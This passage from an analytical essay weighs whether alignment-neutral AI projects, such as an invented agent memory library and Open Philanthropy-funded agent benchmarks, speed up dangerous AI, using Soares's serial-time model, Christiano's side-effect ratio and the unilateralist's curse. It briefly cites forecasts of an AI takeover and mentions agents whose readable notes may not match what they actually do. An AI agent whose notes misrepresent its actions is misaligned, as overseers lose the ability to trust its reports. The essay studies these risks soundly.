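A thought experiment shows how strict these conditions are. If dangerous AI were certain to arrive in ten years, someone might press a button that made five years of research happen instantly, followed by five years without any advance in capabilities. The arrival date would stay the same, and everyone would have five years to study nearly dangerous systems. A real project doesn't guarantee such a pause. At the other extreme, if better memory were all that existing models lacked to be dangerous, supplying it early would make them dangerous sooner without preventing any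 harm.

The condition about time has become much harder to meet since 2023. Suppose that a day of extra progress now slows later progress by half a day, as Christiano estimated for agents, and that the slowdown is spread evenly over two years. If AI reaches the dangerous level after nine months, only three-eighths of the slowdown happens before then, which offsets less than a fifth of the extra day.

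In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, by some point in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, his own argument about overhangs does very little to support a new project today.

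The slowdown after an early push also depends on how much progress is limited by the supply of chips and trained staff and by the number of customers. An early push doesn't make these grow faster, so the field has to wait for them to catch up. If AI systems do more and more of the research themselves, these limits slow progress less, and less of the early gain is lost. The conditions that make an early gain last therefore tend to weaken the overhang argument.

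The invented library causes only a small jump. Its memory adds 20% to the horizon, or about a month of progress, whether it arrives when the horizon is 10 hours or 100. The argument matters more for additions with much larger effects, such as the harnesses that doubled or tripled some models' success at fixing software.

### The AI companies that worried people helped to found

All these estimates could miss the largest effects. People who worried about catastrophic AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since produced a large part of the world's progress in AI. Someone in 2014 who estimated the effects of early discussions about AI risk would probably have counted a few essays, some small grants and a handful of recruits, but missed the biggest consequence, which was new companies competing to build the technology.

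The same can be true of a single research project. Christiano planned to use artificial feedback in his first project on human feedback at OpenAI, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people's ratings. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his part in the research and was not meant to include the companies his colleagues later started.

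Defenders of efforts to recruit people into AI safety answer that anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the wider movement as a benefit. Without the movement, they say, the world might have had similar technology slightly later and understood the danger less. That matters for judging whether the efforts were worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce how much sooner the technology arrived or establish how large that difference was.

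The more relevant reply is that conditions have changed. Ten years ago, few researchers thought very powerful AI was close, so the small group who did could strongly influence who worked on it and who funded it. If there were 200 such people then and there are 20,000 now, ten recruits would have added 5% then but would add 0.05% today. Money is also much less scarce. Anthropic recently had what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster stock market launch, and a little extra publicity for AI is unlikely to bring in investors who had not already heard of it.

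A critic of this reply thinks it counts the wrong people. In the critic's view, many researchers now talk about very powerful AI because it has become respectable, but far fewer think independently about what it will look like, and the rest follow their ideas. The critic's example is Anthropic, which took recursive self-improvement seriously early on and caught up with rivals that had started far ahead. Taking the idea seriously early is a reasonable explanation of Anthropic's success, though the company also had experienced staff and a lot of money. The argument is probably weaker now that the largest companies have openly adopted automated AI research as a goal, since an outsider can hardly give them that idea.

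The reply is therefore convincing for a project that adds a little money or publicity to an industry that already has plenty of both, but less so for one that brings together unusually able people around a new idea, because the next important company or method could still start that way. The assessor can include this possibility as a small chance of a large shift. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the invented library leads to a company that brings stronger AI forward by a year, the expected shift is a little under an hour. This is more than the quarter of an hour from saving researchers time, but far less than the team's high figure of one day. For a residential programme that gathers fifty talented programmers to start AI companies, the chance might be 1 in 200, which would make the expected shift nearly two days.

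## What a lost month costs and what the project must give in return

When a project makes stronger AI arrive a month sooner, everyone preparing for it loses a month. That includes alignment researchers and people who secure computer networks, draft laws or work out how one country could check another's use of AI chips. Some writers on AI risk think that progress which helps everybody equally is harmful, even though safety researchers can use a neutral project as freely as AI developers can.

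### Does faster growth favour unsafe AI?

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether slow economic growth might be good news. He regarded growth as one of the main sources of human welfare, but he expected the long-term future to depend on a race between safe and unsafe AI, and he thought growth would help unsafe AI more. Safe AI seemed to him to need a series of insights, each building on the last, while developers could assemble unsafe AI from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. A field that grows tenfold can try ten times as many pieces at once, but it still has to reach the insights in order. He would therefore rather have unsafe AI arrive by default in 2055 than in 2035.

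He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or avoid chances to speed up growth, which is much the same choice that the makers of a neutral AI project face. He did not want anyone to slow the economy deliberately, since this would probably achieve little and could be risky.

Katja Grace, who also writes about the future of AI, granted his other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect. If the population stays the same, growth means each person gets more done in a working life, as if time had slowed down. One researcher can do in sequence work that would otherwise have been split among several. Even a self-driving car helps, because it gives its owner more hours to think.

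Suppose that building unsafe AI takes W steps of research, and that n people work on it, each completing s steps a year. They finish in W / (n × s) years. A safety researcher working at the same speed completes W / n successive steps in that time. This number doesn't depend on s, so making everyone faster doesn't change it, but adding AI researchers reduces it. Yudkowsky expected a richer world to have more AI researchers, while Grace saw no obvious reason for their number to change much.

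Grace also noted that her argument fails if growth speeds up some activities but not people's ability to think and prepare. That exception probably applies more to AI tools than to the economy as a whole. Software that runs experiments saves time in both capabilities and alignment research, but it may do little for a researcher who lacks a concept they need.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's argument needed too many things to be true at once. He listed five, including that the danger is close, that safety depends mainly on a theory of stable goals, and that the main difficulty of this theory is its serial depth. He gave none of the five more than an even chance, and all of them together less than 1%. Even if the whole argument were correct, he guessed, 1% more economic output for a year would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by a 1% chance gives a loss of 0.00002%, and he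 expected growth to do far more good than that by making war less likely.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even the moon landing. He gave the steps he considered relevant odds of at least 5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 10 to 1, which together imply a probability of about 50%, at least fifty times Christiano's figure. But he said the debate had made him question his conclusion.

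Christiano's better argument was that speeding up everything is neutral, so the effect of growth depends on which things don't speed up. Wars, accidents and disease don't speed up in proportion to research, so faster growth means fewer of them happen before any given technological milestone. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner reaches a related conclusion with an economic model in which even a short stagnation could greatly shorten humanity's future.

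This supports a neutral AI project less than it supports general growth, because a browser tool doesn't make countries more peaceful. The tool might still shorten the world's exposure to nuclear war, if advanced AI would end that danger. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 in 1,000 per year, reaching advanced AI a month sooner avoids a risk of 1 in 12,000. Anyone who thinks a month of preparation lowers the risk from AI by more than that should still regret losing the month.

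### Soares's model of serial time

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI put numbers on the idea in a reply to researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his simplified model, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 are four chunks that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

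The four chunks can run in parallel, so 26 years is enough to finish them all with a year to spare. If a project brings dangerous AI forward by two years, only 24 remain and every chunk ends up a year short. The plan then fails even if the project completes all 900 shareable person-years in return, because the plan also needs the four chunks.

The result depends heavily on how much time there was to begin with:

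| Years until dangerous AI | Without the project | After losing two years |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | plan succeeds | plan succeeds |
| 26 | plan succeeds | plan fails |
| 20 | plan fails | plan fails |

Nobody knows which row applies, so a lost year lowers the chance of success rather than making failure certain. If the time to spare is equally likely to be anywhere from minus ten to plus ten years, losing two years lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, and losing one day lowers it by 1 in 7,300.

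Soares expected the slow parts to be theoretical, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. Observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide among many people. He compared the theoretical work to general relativity, which he doubted anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. He also thought that fields often move forward only when a new generation has learned the old, slightly wrong framework and is young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such changes, five years of frantic work by thousands of people won't be enough.

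This result depends on several assumptions, and readers challenged most of them. One objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can speed up dramatically in wartime. A defender answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another reader thought the model holds only if success requires a complete theory. People might instead succeed with a practical craft good enough to align the next AI system, which then helps them improve the craft before anyone builds the one after.

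Building dangerous AI may also require slow work that can't be divided among more people. If it does, a project that speeds up only the work that can be divided won't make dangerous AI arrive any sooner.

Some forecasters now expect AI to replace human researchers within about a year. If they are right and the slow work takes people 25 years, the model implies that the plan has already failed and losing another month makes no difference. Soares's argument then supports a long pause much more clearly than it supports caution about a small software project, unless AI systems can do some of the slow work.

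### Can AI researchers make up the lost time?

Suppose that, in the last year before AI becomes dangerous, AI systems can do theoretical alignment research at ten times the human pace. They complete ten years' worth of each slow chunk in that year, so people need to have done only the first 15 years' worth. This lowers the threshold to 16 years, meaning the plan works if dangerous AI is at least that far away. Losing two years would still make the plan fail if dangerous AI were 17 years away, but not if it were 26 years away.

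They may also arrive slowly where they are most needed. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* presents research that people can check by experiment or formal methods as the most promising to automate, and expresses hope that this will then help to automate the conceptual part. This order is unfortunate under Soares's model, because work that is easy to check tends to be work that many people could have divided among themselves anyway.

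*Can we safely automate alignment research* describes the worst case as one where AI massively speeds up capability research while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Replying to a comment, its writer accepts that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, and considers restraint extremely important even if automating alignment works.

A participant in the debate under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objected that faster progress also provides more AI labour for safety. The critic who started the debate agreed that this could make up for a lot of the lost time, but not for everybody. AI systems from six months in the future would help AI companies a lot, but they wouldn't make it much easier to get a bill through Congress. Raising funds for a new alignment technique and developing ways to verify how countries use computing power also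 take time.

The objection also depends on which dates move. Suppose AI systems become useful for theoretical alignment research in 12 months and dangerous in 24. If a project brings both dates forward by a month, the systems still have a year to do research, and the loss is one month of human work beforehand. If it brings only the second date forward, they have 11 months. If they work at ten times the human pace, losing that month is equivalent to losing ten months of human work. A project that brought only the first date forward would do some good by giving the systems an extra month.

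### Christiano's three numbers

In 2023 a commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, apparently Christiano, wrote that Soares had offered no real evidence for his view of serial research. The comment proposes a rough calculation for weighing the side effects of safety research, using three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1% or 10% depending on who counts.
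- B is how much a safety researcher speeds up AI as a side effect, compared with what the same person would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to bring AI forward by a month than it is good to advance safety research by a month. The guess is 10.

In one month, the safety field makes one month of safety progress. Its members are a fraction A of all researchers, and each advances AI B times as much as a normal researcher, so together they bring AI forward by roughly A × B months. Each of those months is C times as bad as a month of safety progress is good, so the harm divided by the benefit is A × B × C. With B = 0.1 and C = 10, this ratio is 1% if A is 0.01 and 10% if A is 0.1.

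| Value of B | Harm as a share of benefit if A is 1% | If A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100%, the side effects cancel the whole benefit. If B is 0.1, safety researchers can mostly ignore the side effects, but if B is 10, the researchers would do more harm than good unless the field is very small. Christiano thought the broader safety community puts B near 1, and near 10 for the alignment work it considers good.

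In another discussion, a critic defended a high value by arguing that safety researchers have many of the best ideas about how to build AI. Christiano replied that capability researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that the field persistently overrates cleverness and underrates spending money on bigger models. He thought that when people worried about safety did speed AI up, they mostly did it by correcting this mistake, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did that on purpose, so it is weak evidence about accidental side effects.

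Christiano estimated the ratio at about 1%, because research accounts for less than 30% of AI progress. Much of the rest comes from better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people.

C is larger than 1 because a lost month takes a month from every kind of useful preparation, including law and security. If safety research is one of ten kinds that matter about equally, C is 10. Christiano thought C had been much lower when few people were doing anything useful with the time, and would rise as the rest of the world started to adapt to AI.

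### Why a neutral project can't use this ratio

The 1% to 10% estimate for side effects is a share of a project's safety benefit. The work in an alignment-neutral project doesn't directly produce such a benefit, so a software team can't conclude from that estimate that its own side effects are negligible. The project's net value can be written as S + G − C × L, where S is the safety progress it causes in months, G is any other good converted into the same unit, and L is the arrival shift in months.

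If A and B are both 10% for the safety field, then in a month the field produces 1 month of safety progress and an arrival shift of 0.01 months, so its net value is 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9. A group of neutral projects with the same side effects and no benefits would score −0.1. The harm is 0.1 in both cases. The safety field's progress is worth ten times that, but the neutral projects would need to produce a benefit of at least 0.1 to break even.

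The same difference makes a common defence weaker for neutral projects. In *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, the researcher who worked on decision-theory data argues that nearly every successful alignment project has an unwelcome side effect, so critics must weigh it against the benefits instead of just pointing it out. This is reasonable, but the people proposing a neutral project must first say what its benefits are.

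The benefit must also be something that would not have happened anyway. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, AI companies fund safety research until another dollar spent on it has no more commercial value to them than another dollar spent on capabilities. Suppose a neutral project adds a safety feature worth $100,000 that companies wanted for their own products, and they cut $90,000 from their budgets for similar work. The project has then added only $10,000 of safety, and the companies may spend the savings on capabilities. Work that companies have little reason to fund, such as more ambitious safety research or policy advocacy, is more likely to add its full value.

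### Early months and late months

Preparation may be worth more shortly before AI becomes dangerous than years earlier. Closer to that point, researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments and companies take the risk more seriously. Christiano guessed in 2023 that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe.

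If he is right, the loss from a project depends on which month it removes. Suppose 48 months remain, and a month of preparation is worth 10 in the last year and 1 before that. A project that speeds up progress now makes the last year start a month sooner but leaves it twelve months long, so the loss is 1. If the project speeds up progress during the last year instead, the loss is 10.

One reader of Soares's model made a similar estimate for the period that starts when people understand roughly how advanced AI will work and ends when AI is vastly smarter than they are. The reader guessed that each doubling of that period is worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If the period lasts a year, an extra month is about 0.12 of a doubling and is worth roughly 0.06% to 0.12%. If it lasts four years, an extra month is worth about a quarter as much.

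Christiano thought faster progress was good for safety until around the time of GPT-3, when it became harmful. He suggested that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, developers would have used up the easy improvements sooner and the world would have had longer to respond. Writers at Conjecture put the turning point at GPT-2. Christiano said he might later decide that progress in 2023 was still beneficial, if useful safety research turned out to need more capable systems to study.

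This view partly assumes that early progress slows later progress. Someone at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies advance, replied that the group had found no such slowdown in its preliminary data on AI and other technologies. After a large advance, progress seemed to continue at the same percentage rate. The dataset was small and the analysis was not rigorous. Most of the trends were also still growing exponentially, so they provide little evidence about what happens when growth approaches a limit.

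In Soares's model, losing an early month is as bad as losing a late one, because work that takes 25 consecutive years ends up a month short either way. He also expected the time near the end to be brief, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, researchers publish too much, and computer security is poor.

Christiano's discount may not apply to a project released today either. If an AI takeover is as close as he reportedly now thinks, losing a month now is already especially harmful.

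### Dual use as a ratio

Research is dual-use if it can serve both safety and faster AI development. A LessWrong user suggested judging such work by its ratio of safety gained to time lost, instead of calling it either alignment or capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is plainly both. The user complains that its ratio is too low, because it helps a lot with the obedience a commercial product needs but little with preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone.

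The user also said that people who join an AI company to work on alignment often look for a topic with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. People with many ideas should do better than people devoted to one idea, because they can drop topics with poor ratios.

The ratio of safety to capabilities is useful for comparing two ways of reaching the same safety goal, but it ignores size. Suppose one unit is whatever a fixed amount of labour can discover. Christiano would prefer ten units of safety and one of capabilities to one unit of safety and none of capabilities, even though the second option has the better ratio. If a unit of capabilities is X times as bad as a unit of safety is good, the first option is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so he is right if X is below 9. In his three-number model, X is A × C, which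 is between 0.1 and 1, because the same labour advances the much larger capability field less.

Work that can be split among many people is also hard to compare with serial work, which has to be done in sequence. Soares would say that no amount of divisible work makes up for a missing year of serial work, so adding both into one safety total hides the loss. Most of the ways research might help alignment lie in the future, so researchers can reach whatever conclusion suits them. Another of Soares's readers complained that a solution to alignment wouldn't protect everyone as soon as it existed, because other companies and countries would have to adopt it.

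### The price of the invented library

The team's high estimate of the arrival shift from its invented memory and browser library was one day. At C = 10, the library has to produce about as much safety progress as the whole field makes in ten days to offset that shift. The low estimate, which counted only the time saved by AI researchers, was a quarter of an hour, which would take two and a half hours of the field's progress to offset.

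To see what this means in labour, suppose the safety field has 1,000 people (also an invented figure):

| Value of C | Repayment for a quarter of an hour | Repayment for one day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 weeks of one person's work | 5.5 person-years |
| 10 | 3.4 months of one person's work | 27 person-years |
| 100 | 2.9 person-years | 274 person-years |

A small team could do three or four months of useful safety work, but it could hardly do 27 person-years. The amounts actually needed are probably higher, because newcomers tend to add less than the average member of a field.

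Ordinary use of the library might make up for some of this lost time, because safety researchers can use it too. If it saves them the same 0.04% of their time that it saves AI researchers, they gain at most 53 minutes of progress over the three months before a rival appears, about a third of the two and a half hours lost on the low estimate. To offset that whole loss, safety researchers would need to benefit about three times as much as other AI researchers. On the high estimate, the library would have to make the whole safety field about 11% more productive for three months, which is not believable.

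A project could also make up for lost time by advancing one of the other kinds of preparation that a lost month interrupts. If the library helped people secure power grids and hospitals, and this work mattered as much as safety research, ten days of progress on it would also offset the high estimate of the loss. A tool that advanced all ten kinds of preparation as much as it brought AI forward would cause no net loss, which is Christiano's point that speeding up everything is neutral. The library falls far short of this because it saves no time for a legislature.

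Saved office hours are much harder to convert. Suppose a further year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by two percentage points. Losing a day of preparation then raises that chance by about 1 in 18,000, and losing a quarter of an hour raises it by about 1 in 1.8 million. With eight billion people alive, those risks equal roughly 440,000 and 4,600 expected deaths. On these assumptions, sparing 20,000 users some dull paperwork does not justify either risk.

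The two percentage points are a guess, however, and the estimated number of deaths is proportional to it. Christiano also warned Yudkowsky that when an estimated effect is this tiny, some effect that nobody has counted is likely to be larger. For example, the invented library saves an agent's notes in a form people can read. This could help companies notice when their agents misbehave, a benefit that could easily outweigh the loss of a quarter of an hour. But the library could also do more harm than that loss if it led companies to trust notes that don't match what the agents are doing.

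## Deciding whether to proceed and how to limit the harm

A team's estimate of its project's effects can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the team still has to decide how far to trust it. Other people could usually do the same project, and some may have considered it and decided against it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step too often. One person is enough, and that person is likely to be whoever most overestimates the benefit. This happens even if nobody is selfish and nobody's judgement leans towards action on average. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin did, reportedly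 saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, a project has a true value V. Each of N people estimates V with an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If V is −1, the project is harmful, and each person goes ahead only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 16%. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

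| People who could do the project | Chance that somebody does it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With five people the chance is 58%. If the five vote and accept the result, the project goes ahead only when at least three of them are wrong, which happens about 3% of the time.

People who can't vote on whether to proceed can each require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. One person's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, so each should consider what the others' restraint implies about the project. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad projects are equally common, each of four people should act only if they estimate the project's value to be above 1, instead of above 0.

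*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a similar case, in which fifteen people must decide whether to publish a risky paper and each person's first impression is right 75% of the time. If they all act on first impressions, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time. If they all take into account that the others may hold back, each person who thinks the paper is good should publish it with a probability of only about 15%. By the article's formulas, a harmful paper then gets published 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote makes either mistake less than 2% of the time, so talking to the others is much better than guessing what they think.

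Others' decision not to pursue a project is a reason to expect harm only if they considered it and rejected it, not if they never thought of it or couldn't afford it.

History counts against this argument. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks were responsible for much of what people now regard as progress. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that societies already discourage people from acting alone, by punishing dissenters and denying them money and promotion, and that anyone who wants inaction should point to specific harms. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggested that humanity may have been lucky, since many separate decisions to pursue science could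 amount to one big gamble that happened to turn out well.

The objection is convincing for most software, because mistakes are small and easy to correct. A vote is worth holding when the possible harm is large and the decision can't be undone. Releasing code is such a decision, because nobody can recall it once strangers have copied it.

### A funder asks 47 people

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, planned to fund better measurements of what AI agents can do. Ajeya Cotra, who led the plan, expected this to bring superhuman AI closer. She thought the benefits outweighed this, because good measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near and could trigger precautions when models reached a certain level of capability. To check that she wasn't alone in this view, she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing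 AI risk for several years. Thirty answered, including Nick Bostrom.

Respondents gave their "all-things-considered view" on the main question, "Ignoring opportunity cost, would running this RFP be positive or negative". An RFP, or request for proposals, is an open call for grant applications. Eleven people answered "Positive", fourteen "Lean positive", four "No idea", one "Lean negative" and none "Negative". Their first instincts were more divided, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

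Four people allowed Cotra to publish their written comments. Nate Soares, who answered "No idea", thought there was a good chance such tests would give a false sense of security. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appeared, and would have preferred to put the effort into hard limits on AI. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought the answer depended on how much research into better agents the money would fund. He was comfortable with training runs costing less than $1 million, but not with a $5 million run that trained leading models on many game environments. Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, but thought there was a 50% chance that Cotra could be doing something better with her time, a possibility respondents were supposed to ignore. Jonathan Uesato was also positive, and more confident about tests of dangerous abilities than about tests of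 general ones. The one person who leaned negative did not publish a reason.

Seventeen people didn't reply. Even if all of them opposed the plan, its supporters would still be a majority, with 25 of 47 (53%). But that majority would disappear if two of the 25 had supported the plan only to be polite. People had some reason to be polite, because the survey wasn't anonymous and came from someone with a lot of influence over funding in their field. One critic argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey.

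A shared outlook is a bigger problem. Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to reduce bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. Cotra tried to include every major school of thought, and 25 of the 30 people rated their independence at 4 or 5 out of 5. But they all worked on the same problem and had received her summary of the arguments. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then n opinions are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 30 opinions are worth about two independent ones.

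The survey also left out the public, who would bear any harm, and AI researchers who think the danger is exaggerated. Those researchers would probably have viewed the plan more favourably. The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not an outlier in her field, but much weaker evidence that the plan was good. Respondents were also judging a draft, and the plan's effects would depend on who received the grants.

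### What the grants paid for

Open Philanthropy offered between $300,000 and $3 million per project for benchmarks that tested agents on realistic, difficult work. It refused proposals that mainly aimed to build a better agent. The slides for a public briefing, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, likewise list "Projects to construct more capable LLM agents or tools" as out of scope.

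However, every project had to report results from at least one baseline agent, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some might "incidentally improve on LLM agent design." A poor harness can make a good model look useless, so a conscientious grantee had a reason to build a good harness, even though the rules didn't allow a project to have better agents as its goal.

The call closed in July 2024, after $25 million in grants. That month the forum user defun (2024) pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two grants had gone to professors developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan's project at Princeton received $1,045,620, and Graham Neubig's at Carnegie Mellon received $547,452. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was OpenDevin, a free AI agent for software work that the company later renamed OpenHands. The Carnegie Mellon grant seemed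 to one reader to be directly funding an open-source project that advances capabilities.

Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for web based tasks* states that the grant was for a benchmark, and Neubig's group produced one. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) thank Open Philanthropy for a grant and describe 175 tasks set in a mock software company. The tasks took about 3,000 hours of work to create. The group seems to have delivered what it promised, and nothing shows that it spent the grant on the agent.

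Even so, the benchmark probably helped OpenHands a little. Xu and colleagues used OpenHands as their main agent. With GPT-4o, it completed 8.6% of the tasks, while a rival harness with the same model completed 4.0%, which is good publicity for OpenHands. They also described its failures, such as getting stuck on a welcome message it couldn't close, which is useful information for its developers. They released the tasks and code publicly. They suspect that AI models are better at programming than at office work partly because well-known benchmarks measure programming. If so, a well-known benchmark of office work could lead developers to improve their models at that too.

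The Carnegie Mellon grant probably had little effect on the agent. OpenHands' *In the news* lists funding rounds of $5 million in September 2024 and $18.8 million in November 2025. If the whole grant had gone into the agent, it would have added about 2% to that total. But Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* dates the grant to March 2024, six months before the first round, and early money can matter more.

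One person who replied to defun was mildly sceptical of the grants, but argued that it can be right to pay people for useful work even if they also do harmful work. Funders can easily tell whether a benchmark is good, and the grant might draw the researchers' attention away from building agents. This is reasonable, but a grant that pays for a group's testing can also free its other money for building agents.

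Open Philanthropy's rule covered what a project was for. It did not cover who did the project or what they could do with what they learned. A funder that wants its limits to hold could:

- require grantees to test existing agents without changing them, or set a limit on the time they spend on changes;
- agree in advance whether they may publish any improvement to an agent;
- ask applicants what else they are building and how the project would help it;
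- check the work against these terms before making the last payment.

Excluding everyone who builds agents would rule out many of the people who know how to test them, though it would be simpler. For example, Princeton researchers who test agents also created SWE-agent, the harness that performed well on software bugs.

Open Philanthropy later narrowed its scope. *Request for proposals improving capability evaluations*, from 2025, invited benchmarks relevant to global catastrophes, research on how abilities develop, and secure ways for outsiders to test models. The narrower scope makes a grant's purpose easier to state but doesn't necessarily make its results safer. Under its first call, Open Philanthropy had already funded *Matthew Kenney language model capabilities benchmarking*, a test of how well agents can speed up AI research. Governments badly need the results of such a test, but AI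 companies would also find it very useful as a score to improve.

### Choices that reduce the harm

An assessor who finds a real danger can choose precautions between full publication and abandoning the project. How well each one works depends on which of the three dangers the project poses.

| Choice | Existing agents more dangerous in general | A particular dangerous skill | Stronger AI sooner |
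|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the test but not the agent | works well | works well, unless the test teaches the skill | works partly, since developers can train for the test |
| Keep the tasks private | no effect | works if the tasks describe attacks | prevents training on the tasks, but not investment |
| Release in stages | works if early users reveal the problem | works if the team can still stop | only delays the effect |
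| Restrict access | works well | works well | works if AI developers can't get access |
| Narrow the scope | works well | works if the skill is easy to leave out | works partly, since others can copy the method |

Publishing a test without its agent gives other researchers most of the benefit, because they can run the test on their own agents, but they can't reproduce the published scores. Testing an agent that is already public avoids this problem, as long as the agent is good enough to show what the model can do.

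If a team keeps its tasks private, as METR does with many of its own, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The tasks also don't stay private if the developer pays for the test and asks to see the answers, as happened with FrontierMath.

Releasing a project in stages delays the benefits and may reveal little about rare harms. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it. The team also needs to be able to stop between stages. It can close a service that runs on its own computers, but if the first hundred users can download the code, one of them can give it to everybody else.

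To restrict access, a team must verify its users, watch for abuse and pay for the computers that run the system. It will also turn away some legitimate users, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside service. Restrictions achieve little if an equally good system is freely available, so they are most useful for capabilities that nobody else offers.

Narrowing a project's scope is a relatively easy way to limit harm. For example, a team could build an assistant that works only with calendars and invoices, without a general browser. This makes the product less useful, though. Users of open-source software can also remove limits by editing the code, so leaving a feature out is safer than including it and switching it off.

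A policy for dangerous findings can help with all three dangers. Before the work starts, the team writes down which results would count as dangerous, who will hear about them first, how long it will withhold them and who can overrule the team. Bostrom and colleagues give two precedents from biology. After two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons programmes, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such material and seek outside advice. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause ended when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

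Such a policy takes some time and may force a team to withhold results it would like to publish. It also binds only those who adopt it. A pause like the microbiologists' would be much harder to arrange for agent software, because thousands of hobbyists can write it, whereas the microbiologists were a fairly small profession with expensive laboratories.

Outside critics can also help with all three dangers, but only if they are free to advise against the project. A team could ask a third party to choose the critics, pay them the same whatever they conclude, and collect their answers anonymously. At least one should come from outside the team's field, so that they are less likely to all share the team's outlook. Consulting critics takes time, and showing them a dangerous method spreads it to more people, but they can often judge from a description of what the method achieves.

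### How assessments go wrong

People who have spent a year on a project want it to be safe. Even if they never lie, they tend to check discouraging figures more carefully than encouraging ones. In Cotra's case, the person who wanted to launch the programme chose the voters and wrote the summary they read. She was open about this, whereas most teams don't consult anyone at all.

The best protection against a biased assessment is to write down beforehand which findings would stop the project. If the team can't think of any, the assessment can't affect its decision. It also helps if someone who gains nothing from the project makes the most important estimates, such as how soon a rival would develop the same capability.

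Another common mistake is to adjust a project's harms for what rivals would do without adjusting its benefits in the same way. Suppose the team behind the invented memory and browser library expects it to save each of 20,000 users an hour a week, or about a million hours a year. When the same team estimated how much the library speeds up AI, it assumed that a rival would appear after three months. The same assumption cuts the benefit to 260,000 hours. If rival harnesses would have handled nine-tenths of those jobs just as quickly, the library saves only 26,000 hours, a fortieth of the original estimate.

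A similar mistake is to trace a project's benefits through many steps but its harms through only the first. A team might argue that its benchmark will inform the public, that the public will press for laws, and that the laws will make AI safer. It should then also ask whether the benchmark will impress investors, whether they will fund larger models, and whether rivals will respond. Open Philanthropy wrote that the risks of its call, "while real, were outweighed by the benefits", but it gave no estimate of either. A rough range for each would have let critics say which estimate they disputed.

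The opposite error is to refuse every project for which someone can imagine a harm. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because one person can sometimes block a project that everyone else rightly supports. If a project's true value is +1 and each of five reviewers can veto it, the model gives a 58% chance that at least one of them will. A foundation that lets any reviewer reject a grant will therefore turn down many good ones. It should ask an objector to name the harm, describe how the project would cause it and estimate its size. If a reviewer can do this for a catastrophic harm, the foundation should give the objection a lot of weight, even if the other reviewers outvote it.

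Refusing a project can also do harm. People may miss dangers that its measurements would have revealed, and a careful team that withdraws may leave the work to a careless one. But "someone worse would do it" is also an easy excuse, so a team that gives this reason should be able to name who would take over the work.

### The decision on the invented library

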